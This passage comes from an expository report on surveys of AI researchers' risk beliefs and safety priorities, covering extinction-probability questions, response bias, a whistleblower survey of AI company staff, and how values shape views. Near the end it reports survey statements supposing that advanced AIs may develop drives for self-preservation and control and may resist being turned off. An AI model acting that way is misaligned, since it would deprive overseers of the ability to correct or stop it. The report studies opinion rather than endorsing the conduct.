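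Two thirds of the London team's respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be held responsible for the systems' real-world impacts. O'Donovan and colleagues were surprised, because developers of a technology have often found it easy to shift responsibility for its effects onto users. Many of the written worries were about users, but a respondent can fear what criminals will do with a model and also blame its developer for making it easy. Agreeing did not commit the respondents to anything, though, and "responsible" could mean anything from legal liability to a general duty of care.

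A majority also thought that the technology industry plays too big a role in setting research priorities. Only one in four would let AI companies train models on any publicly available text or images. The share who wanted companies to get the creator's explicit permission was nearly as high among people who worked in industry (43%) as among academics (47%).

### Women and men, firms and universities

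Women wrote about bias more often than men (8% against 4%) and agreed more strongly that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups. Respondents in firms were more likely than university researchers to say that the public worries too much about AI. They also mentioned hype more often (7% against 4%) and jobs slightly more often (9% against 7%). Almost none of them mentioned the environment, compared with 2% of university researchers.

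Some of the smaller gaps could be luck. With 51 categories and five ways of dividing the respondents, 255 comparisons were possible. If all of them were run and no real differences existed, about a dozen would still look significant at the usual 5% threshold. O'Donovan and colleagues ran only some of them, and the gaps on hype and the environment are far too strong to be luck, but the two-point gap on jobs is less certain.

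Respondents' concerns differed at least as much by whether they believed AGI is inevitable as by where they worked. About half agreed that it is. Of these, 5% wrote about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype came up in 2% of answers from those who agreed and 10% from those who disagreed. This makes sense, because someone who doubts that AGI is coming has little reason to fear it and good reason to be irritated by people who promote it. These figures do not show which view came first.

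### A probability instead of a worry

AI Impacts writes to every author it can reach from five leading conferences and one leading journal and asks for forecasts. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the 2023 survey, and *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the December 2024 survey. AI Impacts published the second report only in September 2026, so even the newest answers predate nearly two years of rapid progress.

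Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, gives the exact wording of the extinction questions in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Each respondent got one of three versions at random. The general version asks for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Another version adds a limit of 100 years, and the third counts only cases caused by people's inability to control advanced AI.

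In 2023 the general version had 1,321 answers, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very large numbers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, compared these answers with those of 241 language models and found that the middle 90% of the researchers' answers ranged from 0% to 70%, a spread that a single average describes badly.

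For December 2024, Portfolio reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18.3% on the general version of the question. Across all three versions, with 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2%, and 26% of respondents gave a probability of at least 25%. The Czech technology site SMARTmania also reports a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Hanania writes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that a quarter of the researchers answered 1% or less.

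The median answer doubled in a year, but the mean rose by only about two percentage points. A median can exaggerate small shifts when people answer in round numbers, and here many say 5% and many say 10%, with few in between. In the pooled 2024 answers, 51% of respondents gave 10% or more. If two in every hundred had written 5% instead of 10%, the median would have dropped below 10% and the reported increase would have been much smaller.

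The answers are also not fully consistent. In 2023, the median was 10% for one of the three versions of the question and 5% for the general version. The version with the higher median covers only part of the risk that the general version covers, so its probability cannot be higher. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. Perhaps a more specific scenario seems likelier because it is easier to imagine.

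Forecasts of the technology itself depend even more on wording. In the 2024 wave, the researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked instead about the automation of every occupation, the 50% date was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large, though different definitions may explain some of it.

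Respondents to the AI Impacts survey also rated how concerning various developments would be over the next 30 years, and their answers were much closer to the London results. Portfolio reports that 83% found the spread of false information substantially or extremely concerning, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Between 69% and 72% were that concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers controlling their populations, and growing inequality. The figure was 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals. So respondents to the survey that produced the 10% figure worried more about people using AI than about AI acting on its own.

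Results from a smaller, more recent survey look similar. The news outlet Cybernews questioned 103 researchers in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that most of them saw the major risks in how people might use AI and in its effects on society. Yet 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33.3% thought it somewhat plausible. The percentages are rough because the sample is small, but many of them must have held both views.

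### How one person can give both answers

Imagine that Priya, a university speech recognition researcher, takes part in both surveys. She tells the London team that misuse worries her most, and she tells AI Impacts that there is a 10% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment. She is then among the 97% or so who did not name existential risk in the first survey, but in the more worried half of the field in the second.

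Ines and Tomas, who decided about their hospital tool by multiplying probabilities by deaths, might find her confused. A 10% chance of losing 8 billion people comes to 800 million expected deaths, and cloned voices will never kill nearly that many. They might ask how misuse can worry her more if she believes her own number.

She might be thinking about when the harm would happen. The general question has no deadline, and a 10% chance spread evenly over a century is only about 1 in 1,000 per year, whereas criminals are already cloning voices with methods from her field.

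Or she might be thinking about what she can do. She knows how to build a detector for cloned voices, but can't think of anything that would make extinction less likely. So in the earlier formula, r (the fraction by which an action reduces the probability of harm) is close to zero for extinction. It would make sense for her to spend her career on misuse, even though she thinks extinction would be far worse.

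Both of her answers could also be about extinction. Suppose that 6 of her 10 percentage points come from governments or terrorists using AI as a weapon, and 4 from AI that nobody can control. Misuse would then be her main worry because she thinks it is the most likely cause of extinction, and she would have answered 4% to the version of the question about loss of control.

Finally, Priya may not treat a rough guess as something to act on. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2024) surveyed the American public for *Beliefs about the end of humanity*. The median respondent put the chance of human extinction this century, from any cause, at 5%, but respondents said it would have to be around 30% before preventing extinction became society's very highest priority. Someone who multiplies as Ines does would find that threshold far too high. If AI researchers have a similar threshold, most of those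 who say 10% would still put something else first.

O'Donovan and colleagues' claim that only 3% of AI researchers "prioritise" existential risk is too strong. About 3% of respondents named it when they had to pick one worry. The survey did not measure how many would have named it second, or how many want somebody to work on it.

### Whether the question suggests the danger

Critics say that AI Impacts' questions are alarming and lead researchers to give alarming answers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects that framing a question around extinction promotes the idea that AI poses this danger. A person who has never considered the matter still has to give a number, and almost any number above zero looks like a warning in a newspaper. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking researchers for forecasts treats them as if they had privileged access to the future,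 hides how uncertain they are, and leaves no room for other ways of describing the risk.

Grace replies to several of these points in the *FAQ*. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Half the respondents rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction, and the three versions of the main extinction question came at the end. The median answer was also 5% for a separate question about "extremely bad outcomes (e.g. human extinction)" and among people who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

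Grace correctly uses that last result to show that committed worriers do not account for the 5% median. A critic could answer that people without an opinion are the most likely to be influenced by the question's wording. However, AI Impacts found that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities, so the figure is not just an unconsidered reaction from people new to the subject. Comparing the different versions of the question is less helpful because all of them mention extinction, so the comparison cannot detect the effect of mentioning it.

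The critics' best evidence comes from an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), which Grace discusses. They gave one group of respondents examples of small risks, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". This group's estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.

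Grace doubts that AI researchers who write 5% mean something far smaller. She argues that someone with 0.0001% in mind would round it to 0% or 1%, and that many researchers gave numbers well above 5%, which are hard to explain as failed attempts to write a very small one. She also points out that she knows of only one study that found the effect, and that nobody knows whether the lower numbers are more reliable. These are good arguments against the idea that researchers simply wrote down the wrong number, but they are weaker against the possibility that many people have no settled number and take the scale of their answer from the format. AI Impacts could easily test this by giving the lightning example to a random half of its next sample.

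Some experts refuse to give a number. In 2026 the Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a comparable loss of control over the future, before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at one Swedish university put the risk between 60% and 80%, others thought it was low, and another group said far too little was known to estimate it. If a survey accepts only percentages, people in this last group have to guess or leave the question blank.

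Grace's main point is that people used to assume nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and thousands of survey answers show that this is wrong. She does not claim that the forecasts are accurate, and the surveys would support her point even if the true median were 2%. She also concedes that it is unclear what respondents imagine when they answer. "Disempowerment" covers futures in which everyone survives, and literal extinction may account for only a small share of the probability. A headline that gives the median as the "risk of extinction" leaves out disempowerment, which is half of the question.

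### The same question, different people

Similar questions have produced much higher numbers from people who already care about the subject.

| Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, at any time | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% | 18.3% |
| Leaders and thinkers in AI safety, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
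| Audience at a Harvard event | Adapted from the AI Impacts question | Between 40% and 60% | 50.5% |

The February 2026 figures come from 59 people who were about to attend a summit on existential security and agreed to publish their answers. The question only covered the period up to 2100, which should have lowered their estimates, but their median was still two and a half times that of the AI researchers. Much of the difference probably comes from who gets invited to such a summit. As with alignment researchers, worry draws people into the work, and they then spend their days with others who share it. They may still be right, since they have also studied the question more than most people.

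The Harvard figures come from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), which surveyed the audience before the event began. Its question added a parenthesis about AI advancing "unimpeded" and offered ranges instead of a blank field. The study lists those changes, the passage of more than two years, and the self-selected audience as likely reasons for the high figure. Because these differences all occurred together, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed.

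### A forced choice and a ranking

In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence asked its members about their priorities more directly, by having them choose between two aims. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of the 475 respondents put designing AI systems with "an acceptable risk-benefit profile" ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, and 23% put AGI first.

This is the only large survey among these that made respondents put one aim above another, and 77% chose an acceptable risk profile over pursuing AGI. But the options were unbalanced, because hardly anyone opposes acceptable risk, and a researcher who wants to build AGI quickly may well think its risks are acceptable. In the same survey, 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, so some of the 77% may have turned down AGI because they thought it a poor research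 bet, which would make their answers weak evidence of caution. The question also didn't specify how much time or performance respondents would have to give up for an acceptable risk profile.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used the Delphi method, in which the same experts answer repeatedly and can revise their answers after seeing the group's results. Over three rounds in late 2025, 272 international experts judged 24 risks. They expected the most severe harms over the next five years to come from dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, the centralisation of power, and false information. The list includes risks from both sides of the usual debate over present and future harms.

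Assuming the world carried on as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. "Catastrophe" here meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and a severe cyberattack could pass the second threshold without killing anyone. The 10% figure is therefore not comparable with the median in the AI Impacts survey, though it sounds far gloomier.

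When the experts assumed that people would take pragmatic measures against the same risks, only five stayed above 10%: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, environmental harm, inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. Competitive dynamics and false information were among the five most severe harms but are not on this list, presumably because the experts thought countermeasures would work better against them. The worst dangers may therefore not be the ones most worth spending money on. Someone with a limited budget might do the most good by starting with false information, because it is easier to reduce.

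### Answers without a price

A safety priority is how much weight someone gives safety when it conflicts with other goals, and most of these questions present no such conflict. Open-ended questions are the best way to discover worries that the survey's designers overlooked. Hype, for instance, came up more often than bias, though it would probably not have appeared on a list of harms. But answers to open-ended questions record what comes to mind first, which may depend on recent news, and they don't show how much more the first worry matters than the second.

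Ratings of concern let people say how strongly they feel about each danger, but also let them say they are extremely concerned about every one. Similarly, 72% of respondents in the latest AI Impacts survey wanted more research on AI safety, but they weren't asked what the field should do less of.

In the formula for Ines and Tomas, probability questions are useful for estimating p, the chance of harm, and they roughly fix H, its size, by describing the outcome. The Delphi study also gives some information about r, because it asked about each risk with and without countermeasures. None of these questions measures w, how heavily a person weighs harm that a product causes, or C, the cost of waiting, so two researchers who both answer 10% can still disagree about whether to hold back a new model for three months.

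A better question would state what developers would have to give up for safety. It might describe a model that is ready for release, a 2% chance of serious harm, and a three-month delay that would halve this chance while a competitor goes ahead, then ask respondents whether they would wait. If the survey randomly varied the delay and the danger across respondents, the answers would show at what point developers are no longer willing to delay a release for safety.

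## Who answers the surveys and who is missing

However good its questions are, a survey records only the opinions of the people who answer it. A survey team first needs a list of people to invite, called a sampling frame, and then has to persuade them to reply. The team can miss people at either stage, and it can easily leave staff of the leading AI companies off the list.

### Where the names come from

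No register of AI researchers exists, so survey teams compile their own lists from publications. O'Donovan and colleagues used papers posted from January 2020 to February 2024 on arXiv, a server where scientists share papers before peer review, partly because researchers in firms and the public sector use it too. Luye Bao and colleagues found researchers through Web of Science, an index of published work. AI Impacts invites researchers who published at any of six selective venues in a single year. Its respondents have all had a paper accepted by demanding reviewers, while the arXiv list includes scientists from other fields who only applied an AI tool.

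Priya, the speech recognition researcher, would probably be on all three lists. The lists leave out Ines and Tomas, who build a hospital product and publish nothing, as well as an engineer at a leading AI company whose employer keeps her work secret.

Surveyors can recruit through personal networks and online forums to reach people who are on no list, as Berg and colleagues did with a forum post for alignment researchers, but they then can't calculate a response rate. They can also use an online panel, a pool of people who have signed up to take surveys for money, to request members who work in AI and get results within days. However, the panel company often can't verify members' jobs, and senior engineers are unlikely to fill in questionnaires for a few dollars.

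The word "expert" is also too vague to show who is in a sample. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports on 111 AI experts, some of them graduate students.

### From 99,516 invitations to 4,260 answers

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London invited 99,516 authors to take their survey in the summer of 2024. They sent each author two reminders and offered no payment. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire and 5,318 finished it. The team analysed the 4,260 responses that were complete and had a "yes" on the consent form. The response rate is therefore 7.6%, 5.3% or 4.3%, depending on which count one uses. The team reports 7.6%, close to the 8% in Bao and colleagues' survey.

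In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace gives the London team's rate as 4% and her own 2023 survey's as 15%. Her comparison is a little unfair, because the 15% leaves out emails that bounced and includes people who stopped partway. The gap narrows when both surveys use the same base, every email sent:

| Stage | University College London, 2024 | AI Impacts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 99,516 | 20,066 |
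| Opened or started the survey | 7,595 (7.6%) | 3,270 (16.3%) |
| Finished it | 5,318 (5.3%) | 2,650 (13.2%) |
| Counted as respondents | 4,260 (4.3%) | 2,778 (13.8%) |

The share of invited people who finished was still two and a half times as large for AI Impacts, probably partly because it offered them money. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes a pilot in which the team offered $50 to a random 5% of its list and nothing to another 5%. The paid group replied substantially more often, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The rate fell to 10% in the December 2024 round, according to Portfolio, and AI Impacts then discarded 472 of its 2,052 replies because it had invited those people by mistake.

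A low response rate biases the results only if the people who reply think differently from the people who don't, and nobody knows whether they do.

### When worry affects who replies

About 3.4% of the London team's written answers named existential risk as the main worry. Suppose that researchers with this worry were twice as likely to answer as everyone else. Out of 100,000 invited researchers, say 1,730 have the worry and 8% of them answer, which makes 138 people. Of the other 98,270, 4% answer, which makes 3,931. The survey then shows 138 out of 4,069, or 3.4%, when the true share is only 1.7%. In general,

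true share = s / (s + k × (1 − s))

where s is the share in the survey and k is how many times as likely the worried are to answer as the rest. With s = 0.034 and k = 2, the formula gives 1.7%. If the worried were half as likely to answer, k would be 0.5 and the true share 6.6%.

A larger sample would reduce the random error in the 3.4% figure but would not remove any bias. With 3,718 written answers, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 of a percentage point, and four times as many answers would cut it to 0.3. But if k were 2, the larger survey would still centre on 3.4%, when the true figure would be 1.7%.

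A small survey with a high response rate would be more reliable. If 400 of 500 randomly chosen researchers answered and 14 named existential risk, the share among all 500 would be between 2.8% and 22.8%, whatever the other 100 would have said. For the London survey, the same calculation gives limits of 0.1% and 96%. The extremes are implausible, but the response rate doesn't rule them out.

Some findings would hold even if response bias were large. For existential risk to be the main worry of half the researchers invited, those with other main worries would have to be about 28 times as likely to answer, which is hard to imagine. Results near 50% are much more sensitive to bias. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 10% or more. If these people were twice as likely to answer as their colleagues, the true share would be 34%.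 If they were only 5% more likely to answer, it would be just below half, and the median would no longer be 10%.

The direction of the bias is disputed. People who care about a subject tend to answer questions about it, and in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* the respondents who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. This suggests that people worried about catastrophe are over-represented. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that expert surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about what the field can achieve. O'Donovan and colleagues assume some self-selection in their survey but do not guess at its direction.

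### How AI Impacts looked for bias

AI Impacts did more than most survey teams to check how respondents differed from non-respondents. After the 2023 survey, it took random samples of 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and used public sources to compare the two groups by gender, region, citations, the year they began a doctorate, and whether they worked in industry or at a university.

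The largest difference between respondents and non-respondents was in the share who worked in industry, which was 61% as high among respondents. The share of women was 66% as high. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person on the list, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

These gaps distort the results only if the groups also hold different opinions, and on the extinction questions most of them differed little. The median answer was 5% in both industry and academia. Highly cited researchers were about as likely as everyone else to give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited, so their absence could not change the totals much.

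Respondents could also have quit when they reached the alarming questions, but 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey. Grace worked out the worst case, in which everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question was among the least concerned. The true median would then be the answer at the 45th percentile of the replies, which was 5%, the same as the median of the replies.

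AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents using only information available online. Two men who started their doctorates in Toronto in the same year and have similar jobs and citation counts would look identical in this comparison, even if one filled in the survey and the other deleted the email because he thinks forecasts about AI are nonsense.

Grace partly addresses concerns about who responded by noting that people who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines gave the same 5% median as the whole sample. This is evidence against overrepresentation of people who are already very worried. It is less useful for detecting whether sceptics are missing, because someone who finds the whole subject silly may have thought little about it and still ignore the invitation.

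In 2024 AI Impacts gave people who declined to take part a link where they could explain why. Only 12 used it. Two of them said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research, such as campaigns to slow AI down, or attention going to long-term risks at the expense of systemic problems. Grace thinks such objectors are unlikely to make up as many as a tenth of non-respondents, and says the effect would be small even if they did.

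Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 and seeing how their answers differ. If a random group with a response rate of, say, 50% gave the same forecasts as the other respondents, that would be far better evidence than any comparison of citations.

### Researchers in China

The London questionnaire was available only in English, though O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the people they invited had published in English. Only about 300 respondents said they worked in China, fewer than in the United Kingdom, whose AI industry is far smaller. Researchers who can write a technical paper in English, perhaps with a co-author's help, may still not want to explain their fears to strangers in that language.

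In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia gave a median of 10% on the extinction questions, compared with 5% for those from Europe and North America. They also expected, 11 years sooner, machines that beat people at every task. Since people in Asia were somewhat less likely to respond, Grace infers that an unbiased survey would have made AI look nearer and more dangerous.

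This is reasonable up to a point, but a first degree from Asia is a poor proxy for working in China. The group includes graduates from India, Japan and South Korea, and people who left Beijing years ago for jobs in California. The 10% is therefore a poor measure of opinion among engineers at China's AI companies.

### Inside the leading AI companies

No published survey appears to have questioned a random sample of staff at the leading AI companies. Outsiders have no staff list to sample from, and publications are becoming a worse substitute. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks its own sample probably contains too few researchers from these companies, because they have published less and less at the venues it uses. Giving industry respondents more weight would not solve this, because an industry author who publishes at a conference may work for a bank or a carmaker, and her answers may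 differ from those of someone at OpenAI.

Researchers have therefore approached company staff in other ways. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* draws on interviews with 25 leading researchers from such companies and from universities. The interviews are useful for learning how these researchers reason, but not for estimating how many others agree. A much larger group, 1,386 employees, signed the petition *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), but the signatures don't show whether colleagues who didn't sign disagreed, never saw it or were afraid to sign.

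AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI whistleblowers, is trying an anonymous survey. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta may take part. The core questionnaire takes five minutes and an optional extension another ten. The questions cover what concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up, how companies evaluate concerns and which channels exist for disclosing them. Coventry University helped develop the survey, and the university's ethics board approved it.

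An anonymous survey about company secrets can attract impostors, so AIWI uses four checks. It recruits through routes that give a first indication of who is responding. It looks for odd patterns in how people complete and move through the questionnaire. It includes trivial questions that only an insider should be able to answer, and it removes self-contradictory responses afterwards.

Together these checks should stop most casual pranksters, though a recent ex-employee could probably pass. To protect anonymity, AIWI records no IP addresses and uses no cookies, so it may struggle to notice one person answering several times. It advertises that it collects no metadata, yet it also says it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey. These may be different kinds of data, but a nervous employee might want that explained before taking part.

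Verifying respondents does not make the sample representative. Employees with a grievance have more reason than contented ones to answer a whistleblowing organisation's survey, and every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. AIWI could learn a lot about the obstacles staff face, but not what percentage of staff at Anthropic or Meta face them. It has promised a report but had posted no results on the survey's page by June 2026.

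### Two polls from October 2026

Movchan Agency, a marketing firm, announced in October 2026 that 82% of AI workers had stayed silent about safety concerns in internal meetings. Mousicos (2026), in *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings*, adds that 54% had done so more than once, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% feared losing equity. She does not say alongside these figures how many people answered or how the agency found them, so readers cannot tell whether "AI workers" means people who train models or people who sell chatbots.

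The wording is a problem even if the sample was excellent. Respondents reported keeping quiet about "a safety, capability, or accuracy" concern. The 82% would therefore include an engineer who once failed to challenge an inflated accuracy figure in a sales meeting, and someone who raised ten safety concerns but kept quiet about an eleventh. The headline presents all of these cases as silence on safety. Fear of speaking up may well be common in the industry, but this poll can't show how common it is.

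The Cybernews poll of 103 researchers is better documented. Playtech reports that it ran from 1 to 9 October 2026 and covered people who had published or contributed to AI papers, including preprints. Of the respondents, 43.7% were from Europe, 26.2% from Asia and 21.4% from North America. Playtech also warns that the results are not a consensus of the field. It doesn't report how many researchers Cybernews invited, so the response rate can't be calculated.

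Of the respondents, 39.2% wanted to slow development of the most advanced AI, 15.7% wanted to halt it temporarily and 25.5% wanted to keep the current pace. Playtech's headline reports that almost 40% called for a slowdown. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which apparently describes the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. Both are correct, since the first two figures add up to 54.9%. But with about 100 respondents, chance alone could put that total anywhere from 45% to 65%, and this range doesn't account for who chose to reply. It is therefore not safe to conclude from the poll that more than half of AI researchers in general hold this view.

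The poll gives stronger evidence for a broader finding. When asked about the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% of respondents chose people misusing AI and 20.4% chose AI systems pursuing the wrong goals. That gap is too wide for the small sample to explain.

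## How values and beliefs about AI become a preference for caution or speed

AI researchers disagree about how fast their field should move. In the University College London survey, 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten did not, according to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025). The two groups may have different values, or they may share the same values and disagree about what AI will do. Better evidence could in principle settle a disagreement about facts but not one about values.

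### Direct and indirect effects of a value

A simple model of safety priority has two equations:

risk belief = a × value + k × setting + error

safety priority = b × risk belief + c × value + d × setting + error

"Setting" stands for where a person works and what she stands to gain or lose there. Universalism, a value that means concern for everyone's welfare, can affect her safety priority directly, through c, because someone who cares more about strangers will give up more revenue to spare them the same harm. It can also affect her priority through her beliefs, since caring about strangers may lead her to read about the ways AI hurts them, and so to think such harm more likely. Statisticians call this indirect route *mediation*. The total effect of the value is c + a × b, where a is the effect of the value on her beliefs and b is the effect of those beliefs on her priority. If a is 0.5,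 b is 0.4 and c is 0.1, the total is 0.3, of which 0.2 comes through her beliefs.

A researcher's work setting affects her preference in the same two ways. Owning shares in her employer gives her a reason to favour an early release (d) and a motive to believe that the product is safe (k).

The equations simplify how values and beliefs combine. In the formula for Ines and Tomas, w, the weight on harm that a product causes, multiplies p, the chance of harm, so doubling w adds 0.5 lives to the weighted harm in Ines's calculation and 50 in Tomas's. Values therefore affect preferences most among people who already see danger, and a survey of people who see hardly any could wrongly suggest that values don't matter.

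The direction of causation is harder to establish. Suppose the value acts only through belief, so c is zero, and a and b are still 0.5 and 0.4. With all variables in standard units, the survey correlations will be 0.5 between value and belief, 0.4 between belief and priority, and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 between value and priority. Exactly the same correlations can arise if both arrows are reversed, so that engineers take jobs that reward speed, persuade themselves that AI is safe, and gradually adopt values that fit. They can also arise if a belief about AI shapes both the value and the priority. Surveying more people would measure the correlations more precisely but would not show which explanation is true.

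*What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2023) fits a larger model of this kind to answers from 3,524 American adults. In the model, four "cultural values" (individualism, egalitarianism, risk aversion and scepticism about technology) shape the benefits people expect from AI, which in turn shape their support for using and governing it. The values predicted attitudes well. People who expected benefits were more willing to see AI used, but expecting benefits had little to do with whether they wanted it governed, so enthusiasm for AI and support for safeguards are not opposite ends of one scale. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues acknowledge that models with different causal links could fit the same data, and that the case for theirs is mainly theoretical.

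Scepticism about technology, one of the four values measured, is also partly a belief about risk. Its measure includes the statement that technology "has become dangerous and unmanageable". Anyone who agrees with that will probably be wary of AI too, but this hardly shows that a value is causing the wariness.

They also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate AI course at Georgia Tech, most of whom worked in computing and 12% directly in AI. These students were less individualistic, less averse to risk and more egalitarian than the public. They supported "careful management" of AI more strongly than the public did, and government regulation about equally. The student sample was too small to fit the model, so the indirect route remains untested among AI researchers and developers.

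### Scientists who see high risks and high benefits

The survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues comes closest to testing how values and beliefs about AI become a preference for caution or speed. The respondents worked at American institutions and answered in March and April 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Bao, Calice and Brossard published their analysis in 2025. *Scientists’ Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*, Bao's 2022 doctoral dissertation, gives more detail and appears to use the same survey.

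Respondents rated how likely AI was to have various effects, and Bao grouped the respondents by their ratings of eight of these. Four were benefits: a stronger economy, better national security, better health and help against terrorism. The other four were risks: worse inequality, too much power for some people, threats to personal liberty and lost jobs. None of the eight concerned extinction or loss of control.

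Bao sorted the scientists by latent class analysis. The method assumes that a sample mixes several hidden groups, each with its own typical pattern of answers. A program searches for the group sizes and patterns that make the actual answers most probable. Suppose 90% of both an "ambivalent" group and a "supportive" group expect AI to strengthen the economy, while 70% of the ambivalent group and 5% of the supportive group expect it to worsen inequality. If the ambivalent group makes up 41% of the sample and the supportive group 23%, a scientist who expects both effects is about 25 times as likely to be ambivalent as supportive, because 0.41 × 0.9 × 0.7 is about 25 times 0.23 × 0.9 × 0.05. The analyst repeats the search with different numbers of groups and compares the results using a score that improves with closer fit and worsens with extra groups.

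The published article used latent profile analysis, a closely related method that normally works with average ratings instead of categories. The article's group sizes come from O'Donovan and colleagues. The last column shows how strongly each of the dissertation's groups agreed, on a scale from 1 to 5, that advancing AI quickly is more important than protecting society from its unknown risks.

| Group | Sees | Share, dissertation | Share, article | Puts speed first |
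|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent | High risk, high benefit | 41% | 40.9% | 2.29 |
| Supportive | Low risk, high benefit | 23% | 20.6% | 2.70 |
| Sceptical | High risk, low benefit | 21% | 9.5% | 1.83 |
| Ambiguous | Middling levels of both | 9% | 28.8% | 2.35 |
| Indifferent | Low levels of both | 6% | 0.2% | 2.38 |

The ambivalent group is the largest in both analyses, and its size is almost the same in each. Between the two analyses, the sceptic group shrinks by more than half and the ambiguous group triples. One likely reason is that Bao reduced the seven-point ratings to three levels, so "likely" and "certain" counted as the same answer. Neither figure for the sceptics is reliable enough to quote as their share of AI scientists.

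The question about speed is one of the few in surveys of AI scientists that set safety directly against something else. Every group, including the supporters, averaged below the midpoint of 3. Ambivalent and supportive scientists expected similar benefits but differed about risk, and their scores on speed differ by 0.41. Ambivalent and sceptical scientists saw similar risks but differed about benefits, and their scores differ by 0.46. Beliefs about benefits therefore seem to matter about as much as beliefs about risk. This fits the earlier formula, where lost benefits are part of C, the cost of waiting.

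But the groups also differed in politics, with sceptics the most liberal on both economic and social issues. Across the whole sample, scientists one standard deviation more conservative on social issues rated the risks 0.11 standard deviations lower and the benefits 0.10 higher, other things being equal. The figures for economic conservatism were 0.07 and 0.10. Scientists who deferred more to scientific authority, which Bao measured by agreement that scientists know best what is good for the public, saw slightly lower risks and slightly higher benefits (0.09 each). The strongest link was between believing that science is the best way to understand the world and expecting benefits (0.22), but that belief had no clear relation to perceived risk.

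These links are weak. Together, the value measures explained 4.6% of the variation in perceived risk and 8.6% of the variation in perceived benefit, after accounting for age and gender. The true figures are probably higher, since single questions such as the one on deference are crude measures. The scientists' research fields and collaborations explained less than an additional 1%, but this is limited evidence about the influence of work setting because it leaves out what their employers reward.

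### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

Severin Field's *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* covers catastrophic risks, while Bao asked about everyday ones. Field emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, mostly from academics. Respondents rated nine statements about AI from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) and said when humanity should build AGI, which the survey defined as AI that is better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

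The answers formed two clusters. People with the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that we can always turn them off, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AIs to develop drives for self-preservation and control, and wanted technical researchers to be concerned about catastrophe. Those who saw AI as a tool generally wanted AGI sooner. Respondents who wanted AGI soon averaged 3.4 on whether we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 1.8 for those who never wanted it.

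Average agreement also differed by profession:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
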